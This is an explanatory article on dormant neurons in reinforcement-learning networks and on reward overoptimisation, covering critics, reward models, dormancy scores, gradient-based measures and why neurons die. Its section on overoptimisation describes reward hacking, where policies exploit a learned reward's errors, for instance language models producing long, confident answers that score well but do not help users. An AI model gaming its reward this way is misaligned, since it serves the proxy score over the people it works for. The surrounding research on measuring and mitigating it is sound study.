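# Dormant neurons in trained neural networks and overfitting to a learned reward

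## Neurons, critics and learned rewards

A dormant neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network whose output has fallen to zero, or close to it, compared with the other units in its layer. Dormant neurons tend to accumulate when a network learns by trial and error, and researchers disagree about their effects. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that they impaired the performance of agents trained to play video games. Networks with many dormant neurons were worse at fitting new targets, and scores rose when the researchers gave those neurons new weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, used a similar method to reactivate dormant neurons while fine-tuning an image generator. The generator then overfit more badly to the score that guided its training,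 and the researchers concluded that the dormant neurons had been limiting this overfitting.

Both findings can be true, because the neurons were in networks that served different purposes and the two teams measured results differently. Sokar and colleagues used game scores, while Zhang and colleagues scored the images with models that had played no part in the training.

### What a neuron computes

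A neuron takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the total z through an activation function f:

h = f(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The w's are the neuron's incoming weights. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the output h by a weight of its own, and these are the outgoing weights.

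The activation function f determines what an inactive neuron outputs. The most common choice in reinforcement learning is ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The older tanh function, (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, if a neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 receives the inputs 1 and 3, its total is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. ReLU turns that into exactly 0, GELU into about −0.05 and tanh into about −0.96.

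A ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every input tested is dead in the strict sense, because it outputs exactly zero each time. Under the same condition, a GELU neuron's output is close to zero but not exactly zero. A tanh neuron tends to fail by getting stuck near 1 or −1 whatever the input, so a search for neurons with outputs near zero will miss it.

Networks learn by gradient descent. A loss L measures how wrong the output is, and each step moves every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, to w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The chain rule shows why a dead ReLU neuron tends to stay dead. For an incoming weight, the gradient is (∂L/∂h)·f′(z)·xᵢ, and the slope f′(z) of ReLU is zero wherever z is negative. For an outgoing weight, the gradient is proportional to h, which is also zero. These gradients therefore leave both sets of weights unchanged.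 The neuron can still become active again if earlier layers change and send it different inputs, new data arrive, or someone resets it.

### The policy, the reward model and the critic

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer, whereas reinforcement learning provides only a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The model being trained is called the policy. It receives a state (the screen of a game, or a prompt and a half-finished image), chooses an action, and collects rewards along the way. Training makes the actions that turned out well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reduces the update to the direction in weight space that makes an action more probable, multiplied by a number that measures how good that action was.

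In a video game, the reward is the score. Nobody has a formula for a good picture, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate human judgements. Its score is the learned reward. People compare pairs of outputs, and the usual training method assumes that they prefer A to B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. Under this assumption, if A scores one point higher than B, about 73% of judges would pick A. In the standard set-up, developers freeze the reward model before training the policy.

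The critic is another network, trained alongside the policy to predict the expected reward from the policy's current state. Suppose the critic predicts 6.0 for a prompt and the finished image scores 6.5. The difference, +0.5, is the advantage, and the update makes the choices behind that image more likely. If an image for the same prompt scores 5.5, the update makes the choices behind it less likely, even though 5.5 might be a good score for another prompt.

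| Network | Takes in | Puts out | When its weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A prompt or the state of a game | An image, a text or a move | Throughout training |
| Reward model | A prompt and a finished output | The learned reward | Before the policy's training, then no more |
| Critic | A prompt and a partly finished output | A forecast of the reward | Throughout training |

The critic and the reward model are easy to confuse because each turns an image into a number. In the image-generation study, Zhang and colleagues built the critic by adding a small trainable network on top of the reward model's encoder, which converts an image into a list of features. The claim that dormant neurons act as a regulariser is about the neurons in that small network. The policy had almost no dormant neurons, and resetting the few it had made no clear difference.

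The game-playing agents were structured differently. Most of the experiments by Sokar and colleagues used DQN, which has no separate policy. One network predicts the future reward of each available move, and the agent plays the move with the highest prediction, so a poor prediction leads directly to a poor move.

In the image generator, the link is less direct. Lambert gives the standard result that subtracting any forecast that depends only on the state leaves the average direction of the policy's update unchanged. In theory, the forecast only reduces noise, so a critic with many silent neurons would make the updates noisier without changing their average direction. Practical algorithms depart from this theory, for instance by reusing old samples and clipping large updates, so the critic may well matter more than that. But anyone who claims that critic neurons restrain the policy still needs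 to explain how they affect a separate network.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

A learned reward only approximates human preferences, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. The invented figures below illustrate the typical pattern. The left column shows the policy's distance from its starting point, and both scores start at zero.

| Distance from the starting model (d) | Learned reward | True quality |
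|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

Someone who watched only the learned reward would keep training to the bottom row and end up with a model no better than the one they started with. This is reward overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking. In language models, it produces long, confident answers that score well but don't help the user. Zhang and colleagues saw image generators settle on one style, with the same sunlight and grassy background even for a prompt like "shark".

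Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

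They expressed distance as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity that is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they drift apart. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one the small reward model likes best. There the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

with α and β depending on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. (The true-quality column in the table is this formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25.) Under reinforcement learning the form was d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls, with its peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at up to n = 60,000, where it held. The gold reward was still a model's opinion, so the experiment measured how far one model drifts from another and took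 that as a stand-in for drift from people.

Two of these results bear on dormant neurons. Best-of-n sampling changes no weights and uses no critic, yet the gold score still peaks and falls. Overoptimisation therefore does not need a critic, and dormant neurons in a critic could at most speed it up or slow it down. Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the gold score and the reward model's score was nearly the same. Less capacity in the policy did not mean less overoptimisation, but they did not test whether the same is true of a critic.

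How far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Past K ≈ log M, further optimisation brings no additional gain and risks harm. Adding data raises the achievable gain slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The judge in these experiments was again a large model rather than people.

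Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, though writers often use the words interchangeably. According to Lambert, an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised model does get better at earning the learned reward, even on new prompts, but that reward was the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues describe overoptimisation as overfitting to the reward model, and their explanation borrows from research on overfitting in the strict sense. Applying that research to overoptimisation is an inference, and much of their explanation depends on it.

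### Regularisers, plasticity and primacy bias

A regulariser is anything that limits how closely a model fits its training signal. The usual one in this field is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. It does not reliably prevent overfitting. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping and gave no more gold reward at a given KL divergence than training without it, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

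In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often occurs at sharp peaks, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot. They penalise the squared length of the policy's gradient to steer training towards flatter regions. This worked better than a KL penalty across their language-model experiments. Their set-up had no critic and instead compared each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

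Developers add both of these penalties on purpose, whereas dormant neurons would be an implicit regulariser, a restraint that arises from training itself.

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data or targets. A network can lose it through primacy bias, the tendency of a reinforcement learner to overfit its earliest experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this bias with a deliberately extreme test. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged runner collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million more steps of experience.

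In a companion experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step learned badly, but a new agent that started with the failed agent's stored experience learned fast. The data were therefore good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them. Nikishin and colleagues got better results by periodically resetting some or all of the layers to new starting values, and they suggested viewing these resets as a form of regularisation.

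Agents collapse when they make many updates per step, which Nikishin and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Sokar and colleagues found that dormant neurons multiply during the same kind of collapse and suggested lost capacity as a cause. An agent could easily have both problems, since a network that has overfitted to its first data may have few responsive neurons left to learn from later data.

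Lost plasticity and reduced overfitting could likewise be two descriptions of the same change. A critic with fewer working neurons can represent fewer functions, so it fits its targets less closely. When the target is a game score, this is called lost plasticity because everything the critic misses is useful information. When the critic is trained on a learned reward, part of what it misses is the reward model's mistakes, so the same change looks more like regularisation. The critic's loss measures only the distance to the target, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

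On this reading, whether dormancy is good or bad depends on how reliable the target is. If this reading is correct, any method that restores a critic's ability to fit a flawed reward should make overoptimisation worse, whether or not it affects dormant neurons.

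## How to count dormant neurons

Testing that prediction requires counting the dormant neurons in a critic before and after changing it. The count depends on choices such as the threshold, the inputs and the formula. Researchers make these choices differently, so published shares of dormant neurons are comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

### The dormancy score

The most common procedure comes from Sokar and colleagues, who compare each neuron with the others in its layer. For neuron i in a layer of H neurons, the dormancy score is

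sᵢ = aᵢ / [(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_H) / H]

where aᵢ is the neuron's mean absolute activation, meaning the average size of its output over a set of inputs, ignoring the sign. The neuron is dormant if sᵢ ≤ τ. A count takes four steps:

1. Run a batch of inputs through the network and record the output of every hidden neuron.
2. For each neuron, average the absolute values of its outputs.
3. Divide each average by the mean of these averages for the layer.
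4. Count the neurons with scores at or below τ, and divide by the number of neurons to get the dormant share.

The absolute values are needed for functions such as tanh. A tanh neuron that outputs 0.9 on half of the inputs and −0.9 on the other half responds strongly, but its plain average is zero.

Here is an invented layer of six neurons. The last column shows the scores after neuron A becomes much more active and the other five stay the same.

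| Neuron | Mean absolute activation | Score | Score when A rises to 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.4 | 5.64 |
| B | 3 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| C | 2 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's mean starts at 10/6, or about 1.67. Neuron F is dormant at τ = 0, and both E and F are dormant at τ = 0.1. When A rises to 94, the mean rises to 16.7 and D also becomes dormant at τ = 0.1, although its own output hasn't changed. One overactive neuron has raised the dormant share at that threshold from 33% to 50%.

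The opposite error is also possible, because the score can't detect when all of a layer's outputs have shrunk by the same factor. If every output fell to a thousandth of its size, the scores would stay the same. If every neuron in the layer is dead, the formula divides zero by zero, so the code needs a separate rule for that case.

Sokar and colleagues write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but their formula makes them average 1. In the example they sum to 6, the number of neurons. The largest hidden layer in their DQN agent has 512 neurons. If its scores summed to 1, no more than nine could be above 0.1, so with τ = 0.1 at least 503 of the neurons would count as dormant, however active they were.

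### Choosing a threshold

At τ = 0 the count includes only dead neurons, and overactive neighbours can't affect it. Sokar and colleagues used this setting to show that dormant neurons accumulate during training, and Zhang and colleagues used it in the image study. To choose which neurons to reset, Sokar and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.1, because their agents performed better with it than with 0 or 0.025. That is a good reason to use 0.1 for resets, but it doesn't show that a neuron with a score of 0.09 is useless.

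Such a neuron may still have a large effect, because the score leaves out outgoing weights. If neuron E in the example has an outgoing weight of 100, it adds 5 on average to a neuron in the next layer, while neuron A with an outgoing weight of 1 adds only 4. Continual backpropagation, another reset method, instead multiplies a neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights. Sokar and colleagues tried both measures for choosing which neurons to reset and got similar game scores, so the difference may seldom matter in practice.

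Small differences in the rule can greatly change the count. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a way of reinitialising networks, counts neurons with scores strictly below τ, so at τ = 0 it would count none, since no score is negative. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues for its method but counts neurons with activations below a fixed value, such as 0.00001, without dividing by the layer's mean. The example layer has one dormant neuron under that rule, both before and after A rises.

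### Choosing the inputs

A neuron's score depends on the inputs used to measure it. At τ = 0.1, Sokar and colleagues found about the same dormant share with batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 inputs. A small batch is riskier at τ = 0, because a single positive output shows that a neuron isn't dead, and a small batch may miss it. If a neuron responds to one input in 1,000, a random batch of 64 has a 94% chance of containing no such input, and even a batch of 1,024 has a 36% chance.

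A bigger batch doesn't help if the inputs are unrepresentative. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes its scores on a stored sample of the observations the agent trained on. For an image critic, a batch of only the early, noisy stages of generation could miss activity in neurons that respond to nearly finished pictures. The problem grows when several agents learn together. *PRIME* (2026), which trains teams of drones to provide emergency communications, reports that agents' dormancy measurements differed by 5 to 18% in the policy layers, and concludes that data from a single run aren't enough for a team.

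The critic's inputs also change during training, because the policy produces different outputs. Someone comparing two saved copies of a critic should therefore run the same inputs through both, so that any difference in the count comes from the network. A second count, using the policy's latest outputs, shows how many neurons respond to the inputs the critic now receives.

### Combining layers and networks

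Two common methods combine the counts for separate layers into one figure. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, adds up the dormant neurons in every layer except the last and divides by the total number of neurons. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents that learn a series of tasks, calculates the percentage of dormant neurons in each layer and averages those percentages. If 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer are dormant and none of the 64 in another are, the first method gives 44% and the second gives 25%.

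Either figure can hide which layer has the problem. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) trained an image classifier on a long series of tasks and tracked each layer separately. The first two layers stayed active while the later ones became nearly inactive.

The same applies to separate networks. In the image study, the policy's neurons were mostly active, so a combined figure for the policy and critic would be low even if many of the critic's neurons were dormant.

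### Checking whether the same neurons stay dormant

A steady dormant share of 30% could mean that the same neurons stay silent throughout, or that different ones fall silent and recover. Sokar and colleagues distinguished these cases with the overlap coefficient. For two sets of dormant neurons X and Y, recorded at different times, it is

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set. If 10 neurons were dormant earlier, 40 are dormant now, and 9 are in both sets, the overlap is 0.9. Nearly all the neurons that were dormant earlier are still dormant, even though many others have become dormant since.

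In DQN's last hidden layer, the overlap coefficient between the current and past sets of dormant neurons rose during training. Part of this rise could have been chance, because large sets overlap more than small ones. If 90% of the layer is dormant now, a randomly chosen earlier set would have an expected overlap of 0.9. The coefficient is evidence that neurons stay dormant only when it exceeds both the current and the past dormant share of the layer.

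A second experiment avoids this problem. Sokar and colleagues permanently removed neurons that they found dormant during training, and the agents' scores didn't change. If many of those neurons had been about to recover and become useful, removing them should have lowered the scores.

### Where the score misleads

The dormancy score uses low output as a sign that a neuron contributes nothing. This works well for dead ReLU neurons. With other activation functions, the score can miss useless neurons whose output is not low and wrongly count useful neurons with low output as dormant.

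A tanh neuron stuck at 1 has a mean absolute activation of 1, the highest possible. The layer's mean can't be higher, so the neuron's score is at least 1, and it isn't counted as dormant at any threshold below 1.

*Hadamard Representation* (Kooi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that these neurons can also do harm. The next layer multiplies their constant output by a weight, which has the same effect as adding to its biases. For example, 20 neurons stuck at 1 with outgoing weights of 0.1 add 2 to the total of a neuron in that layer on every input. In DQN agents playing the game Seaquest, the stuck neurons' contribution to the predicted rewards grew until it was about as large as that of the working neurons.

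Kooi and colleagues counted stuck neurons by estimating how tightly each neuron's outputs cluster around a single value. Averaged over eight Atari games, about 40% of neurons were dormant in DQN agents with tanh and about 60% in agents with ReLU, yet the tanh agents scored lower. Under PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy and a critic together, the two functions performed about equally well. The researchers attribute tanh's lower scores under DQN to the hidden biases. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two functions differ in other ways too, but it does show that an agent with a lower share of dormant neurons isn't necessarily better.

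Their remedy is to multiply the outputs of two parallel tanh layers, so that a product gets stuck only if both factors do. If neurons got stuck independently, this would cut a dormant share of 39% to about 15%. The measured share was 30%, and game scores rose by 13%. The same change raised the scores of two robot-control agents by 17% and 18%, although they already had almost no dormant neurons. A change can therefore reduce dormancy and improve performance without the reduction causing the improvement. The image study has the same problem, because resetting neurons in a critic may have effects that don't depend on dormancy.

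GELU creates the opposite problem. At a total of −2, its output is close to zero but its slope is about −0.09, so gradient descent can still change the incoming weights. Depending on the rest of the layer, the neuron may count as dormant even though it can still learn. Smooth functions like GELU are common in language models, and researchers have adapted the score for these models. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a single relative threshold doesn't suit functions with such different output ranges, and sets separate criteria for each.

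Two common features of modern networks make low activations harder to interpret:

- **Layer normalisation** subtracts the layer's average from each neuron's value and divides by the layer's spread. Each result then depends on the other neurons, so one neuron can fall silent because others have become more active.
- **Residual connections** add a block's input to its output. If the input is 3 and a silent neuron contributes 0, the sum is still 3, and a count taken after the addition will treat the neuron as active.

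### Measuring gradients

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed counting the neurons that have stopped learning, however large their outputs. Their measure, GraMa, has the same form as the dormancy score:

Gᵢ = gᵢ / [(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_H) / H]

Here gᵢ is the average size of the loss gradient at neuron i, and the neuron is inactive if Gᵢ ≤ τ. Training already computes these gradients, so the measure requires little extra computation.

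The researchers prove that in a plain ReLU network, every dead neuron also has a GraMa score of zero. Their proof uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's total z, before the activation function, and code that computes the score has to use the same gradient. The gradient with respect to the neuron's output h depends on the outgoing weights, so it can be large even when the neuron is dead.

The reverse isn't true, since an active neuron can have a GraMa score of zero. This happens right after a typical reset, which gives a neuron new incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron responds to inputs again, but its output can't affect the loss, so no gradient reaches its incoming weights until its outgoing weights are no longer zero. A GraMa count taken immediately after a reset would be misleading.

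The main test used BRO-net, a network with residual connections and layer normalisation that controls simulated dogs and humanoids. Liu, Wu and colleagues compared resets guided by GraMa with ReDo, Sokar and colleagues' method, which uses the dormancy score. Both methods treat the chosen neurons in the same way, so they differ mainly in which neurons they choose. The table gives performance relative to the same agent without these resets, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation.

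| Task | Resets guided by GraMa | ReDo |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing | 1.21 ± 0.03 | 1.17 ± 0.07 |
| Humanoid running | 1.16 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| Dog standing | 1.12 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.12 |
| Dog walking | 1.08 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |

With only three runs, the gap for the standing humanoid could be noise. On the other three tasks, agents did slightly worse with ReDo than with no resets, while GraMa's resets helped. In the dog-walking task, the researchers found that ReDo missed neurons with small gradients and reset others with large ones. Removing the neurons that GraMa identified also did less harm than removing those with low dormancy scores.

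In a plain ReLU classifier, the two kinds of reset worked about equally well. The dormancy score is therefore adequate for simple networks, and the case for using gradients is strongest in complex ones. In agents with tanh, however, the share of inactive neurons kept rising despite GraMa's resets.

*PRIME* describes an index called ReSiN, which selects a neuron for resetting only if both its activation and its gradient are low. This avoids resetting neurons that have low activations but are still learning, but it would miss a tanh neuron stuck at 1.

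### Comparing gradients with weights

A gradient of a given size matters less to a neuron with large weights, because it changes them by a smaller proportion. *Stagnant Neuron* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the size of the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights by the size of those weights. It averages this ratio over a period of training, then divides the average by the layer's mean. It counts a neuron as stagnant if the result is below 0.25.

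Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with gradients of size 0.1, but one has weights of size 10 and the other has weights of size 1. Their gradient-to-weight ratios are 0.01 and 0.1, and the layer's mean ratio is 0.055. The first neuron scores 0.18 and is stagnant, while the second scores 1.8. A measure based on gradient size alone would give them the same score.

The researchers studied teams of agents in StarCraft battles and simpler games. A "mixing network" combined the agents' individual predictions. Its shares of dormant, GraMa-inactive and stagnant neurons changed differently during training, so the three measures are not interchangeable. ReDo and a related method worked better when they selected stagnant neurons instead of dormant ones.

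In another experiment, Liu, Gao and colleagues trained a network on a small game and froze some of its neurons by setting their gradients to zero, which didn't directly alter their outputs. The more neurons they froze, the larger the network's errors became, so neurons that can't learn can do harm even when they aren't silent. This was an extreme version of the problem, because naturally stagnant neurons still receive small gradients. Freezing neurons could help test the regulariser claim, because it makes a critic less able to learn but doesn't silence any neurons.

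Both gradient measures can be unreliable with Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam rescales the gradient for each weight before taking a step, so a small gradient doesn't always produce a small change in the weight. Recording how far the weights move would avoid this problem.

### Measuring how often a neuron fires

Robine and colleagues measure how often a neuron is active and ignore how strongly. A ReLU neuron's firing rate is the fraction of inputs for which its total is positive. In a layer with a mean activation of 1, a neuron that outputs 50 on 1% of inputs and zero otherwise has a dormancy score of 0.5 and a firing rate of 1%. A second neuron that outputs 0.1 on half of the inputs and zero otherwise has a score of 0.05 and a firing rate of 50%. At τ = 0.1 only the second neuron is dormant, although it distinguishes between inputs far more often.

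Firing rates also reveal neurons that are always on. A ReLU neuron with a firing rate of 100% always passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so it adds nothing a linear network couldn't compute. The next table shows how three of the measures treat four kinds of neuron, using the neuron's total for GraMa.

| Neuron | Dormancy score | GraMa score | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, total always negative | 0 | 0 | 0% |
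| ReLU, total always positive | Often high | Usually above 0 | 100% |
| tanh, stuck near 1 | About 1 or more | Near 0 | No clear definition |
| GELU, total always near −2 | Low but above 0 | Usually above 0 | 0% |

In the experiments of Robine and colleagues, a dormant count alone would sometimes have been misleading. In the long series of image-classification tasks, ReDo removed most of the neurons that never fired, but many neurons then fired on 75 to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. In a second experiment, where a classifier had to learn more and more categories, 62.3% of its neurons were dormant at the end with ReDo, compared with 50.0% with no remedy (τ = 0.01). A method for removing dormant neurons doesn't always reduce their number, so a study that uses one needs to report the count.

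Robine and colleagues also control firing rates without resetting any weights, by adding an adjustable offset to each neuron's total. After each batch, they raise the offset by 0.001 if the neuron fires too rarely and lower it by the same amount if it fires too often. With a target of 50%, accuracy improved in both image experiments, although the gain in the first was only about one percentage point. The best target depends on the network. In one design with layer normalisation, firing rates were already spread widely, and forcing them all to 50% lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

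They then applied the method to Rainbow, a more advanced version of DQN, on six Atari games. It had the best score or tied for the best in all six, but only after they switched it off in the value head, the part of the network that predicts how good a state is. Switching it off there consistently improved performance. The value head does a similar job to a critic, so in this case keeping value-predicting neurons active did harm. The researchers don't explain why, but overfitting to a flawed learned reward can't be the reason, because the reward was the real game score.

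## How to find out why neurons went dormant

Counting a critic's dormant neurons doesn't show why they went dormant. They may have done so in the first few hundred steps because the learning rate (the step size η) was too high, or gradually because the critic's targets kept changing. The cause matters for the regulariser claim. A high learning rate, for example, affects everything the critic learns, so a difference in overoptimisation between two critics could come from the learning rate itself rather than from the dormant neurons.

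### How a neuron gets stuck at zero

A ReLU neuron gets no gradient from an input that makes its total negative. Over a training set of N inputs, the gradient for the incoming weight wᵢ is an average:

∂L/∂wᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ δₙ · f′(zₙ) · xₙᵢ

Here zₙ is the neuron's total for input n, xₙᵢ is the i-th number in that input, and δₙ is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. If the total is negative on every input, every term in the sum is zero, however large the errors are. The same is true for the bias and the outgoing weights. A single input with a positive total is usually enough for the neuron to start learning again, so a neuron that outputs zero on 999 of 1,000 inputs can still learn from the remaining one.

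One large step can put a healthy neuron in this position. Suppose a neuron has a single weight of 1 and a bias of 0, and its output is the network's prediction. It has learned to output 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and then the correct answers halve. If the loss is the average squared error, the gradient is 4.67 for the weight and 2 for the bias. The table shows the neuron's totals after one step at two learning rates.

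| Input | New target | Total before the step | Total after a step with η = 0.1 | Total after a step with η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.87 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.40 | −1.8 |

The smaller step brings all three predictions close to their new targets. The larger step goes in the same direction but overshoots, leaving a weight of −0.4 and a bias of −0.6. The neuron now outputs zero for every input. All three predictions are wrong, but the gradient is zero, so further steps can't correct them.

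### What can revive a dead neuron

Changes in earlier layers or in the training data can revive a dead neuron, but they may not. The neuron passes no gradient back, so earlier layers change only in response to other neurons. The neuron in the example has a negative weight and a negative bias, so it responds only to inputs below −1.5. If its inputs come from another ReLU layer, they are never negative, so new data can't revive it. A neuron with at least one positive incoming weight has a better chance of reviving.

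Weight decay shrinks parameters by a small fraction at every step, even when the gradient is zero. Whether this can revive a dormant neuron depends on which parameters it shrinks. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1, a bias of −4 and inputs no larger than 3, so the weighted input plus the bias is at most −1. If weight decay shrinks only the bias, by 1% per step, the neuron responds to the largest input again after 29 steps. If it also shrinks the weight by 1% per step, the total gets closer to zero but never becomes positive.

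*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) proposes another penalty on the weights, which discourages each layer from stretching some signals and shrinking others. The penalty acts on the weights directly, so it can change a dead neuron's weights when the loss can't. The researchers found that it can reactivate some of these neurons.

### Inputs that lie far from zero

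Some neurons are dead before training begins. According to Norton's *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Simon, Adams and Zou had linked this to the inputs' offset, which is the distance from zero to the average input, divided by the spread of the inputs around that average. They studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a sum of simpler parts. Norton found that a larger offset also left fewer neurons alive at the end of training in other networks, including game-playing agents and image classifiers.

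Suppose a neuron has a weight of −0.5 and no bias, and its inputs range from 9 to 11. Its totals range from −5.5 to −4.5, so it is dead. If someone subtracts the average of 10 from every input, the totals range from −0.5 to 0.5 and the neuron responds to about half of the inputs. When inputs have a large average offset from zero, a neuron with random weights tends to be on for all of them or off for all of them.

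Norton studied Atari agents in which an encoder with fixed random weights converted each screen into 3,136 numbers and passed them to a layer of 64 ReLU neurons. In Pong, most of the screen is a bright background that never changes, and the encoder's output had a median offset of 27.5. Only 3 to 6 of the 64 neurons were still alive after training, compared with 59 to 63 when Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen. The experiments don't show how many neurons were dead before training and how many died during it.

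The game and its rewards were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The change also sped up learning. Every agent with it reached a training score of 18 out of a possible 21 within 5 million steps, while none without it did in 50 million. But in Breakout, the change kept more neurons alive without clearly improving the average score. Most of these comparisons used one run per setting. Changing the offset also changed the overall size of the inputs, so the effects of offset and size are hard to separate.

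Having few live neurons didn't prevent an agent from playing well. In an earlier study by Norton, a Pong agent with only three live neurons in this layer reached a score of 18.8, although agents of this kind needed far more training than usual.

The critic in the image study also receives its inputs from an encoder, so its neurons could be dead for the same reason. This is easy to check, because measuring the offset takes one pass over a sample of inputs and no training.

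### Why neurons die more often than they revive

Training usually estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to every step. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) argues that this noise can make neurons dormant but can't revive them. It moves the weights of live neurons at random, and sometimes pushes a neuron to a point where its total is negative on every input. The neuron's gradient is then zero in every batch, so there is no noise to push it back.

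Their simplest model reduces a neuron to a single number w. It starts at a positive value w₀, moves at random, and stops for good when it reaches zero. The probability that it is still positive after time t, which corresponds to the number of training steps, is

P(alive) = erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With w₀ = 1 and η = 0.01, the probability is 68% after 100 steps, 38% after 400 and 8% after 10,000. Halving the starting distance from zero has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate or the number of steps.

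In this model every neuron eventually dies because the model contains only noise. In real networks, however, deaths level off once the network fits its training data, because the gradients and their noise shrink. The model best describes neurons whose output has little to do with the task, since the loss doesn't push them in a consistent direction.

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested the idea on a small network, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They isolated the noise by taking the gradient for a single example and subtracting the gradient for the whole training set. A network updated with this noise alone learned nothing useful, but about as many of its neurons died as in ordinary training.

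The next experiment used artificial Gaussian noise, which doesn't depend on the gradient. Adding it to every neuron's weights led to far fewer dead neurons, because the noise could also revive them. When the noise was added only to live neurons, many more died. This comparison is the strongest evidence that gradient noise can kill neurons but not revive them, since the two conditions differ only in whether dead neurons receive noise.

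The researchers also measured how often neurons revive in a larger network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The number of dead neurons rose suddenly early in training. With the Adam optimiser, over 99% of the neurons that died never revived. With a simpler optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, about 75% of the neurons that died were still dead at the end of training. Most revivals came when the learning rate fell, and most revived neurons soon died again.

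### Learning rate, batch size, regularisation and optimiser

A higher learning rate and a smaller batch both make training noisier. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that both led to more dead neurons in ResNet-18, even when they kept the number of steps the same for every batch size.

The number of inputs to a neuron may also matter. Under Adam, one step usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate, but these changes add up if they all push the neuron's total in the same direction. With 3,136 inputs that average 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, one step can lower the total by about 0.3. Norton found some evidence that neurons die more often when the product of these three numbers is large, although it was weaker than the evidence for the offset. Dividing the layer's learning rate by 49 in Breakout left 36 to 46 neurons alive instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored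 lower, perhaps because they learned more slowly.

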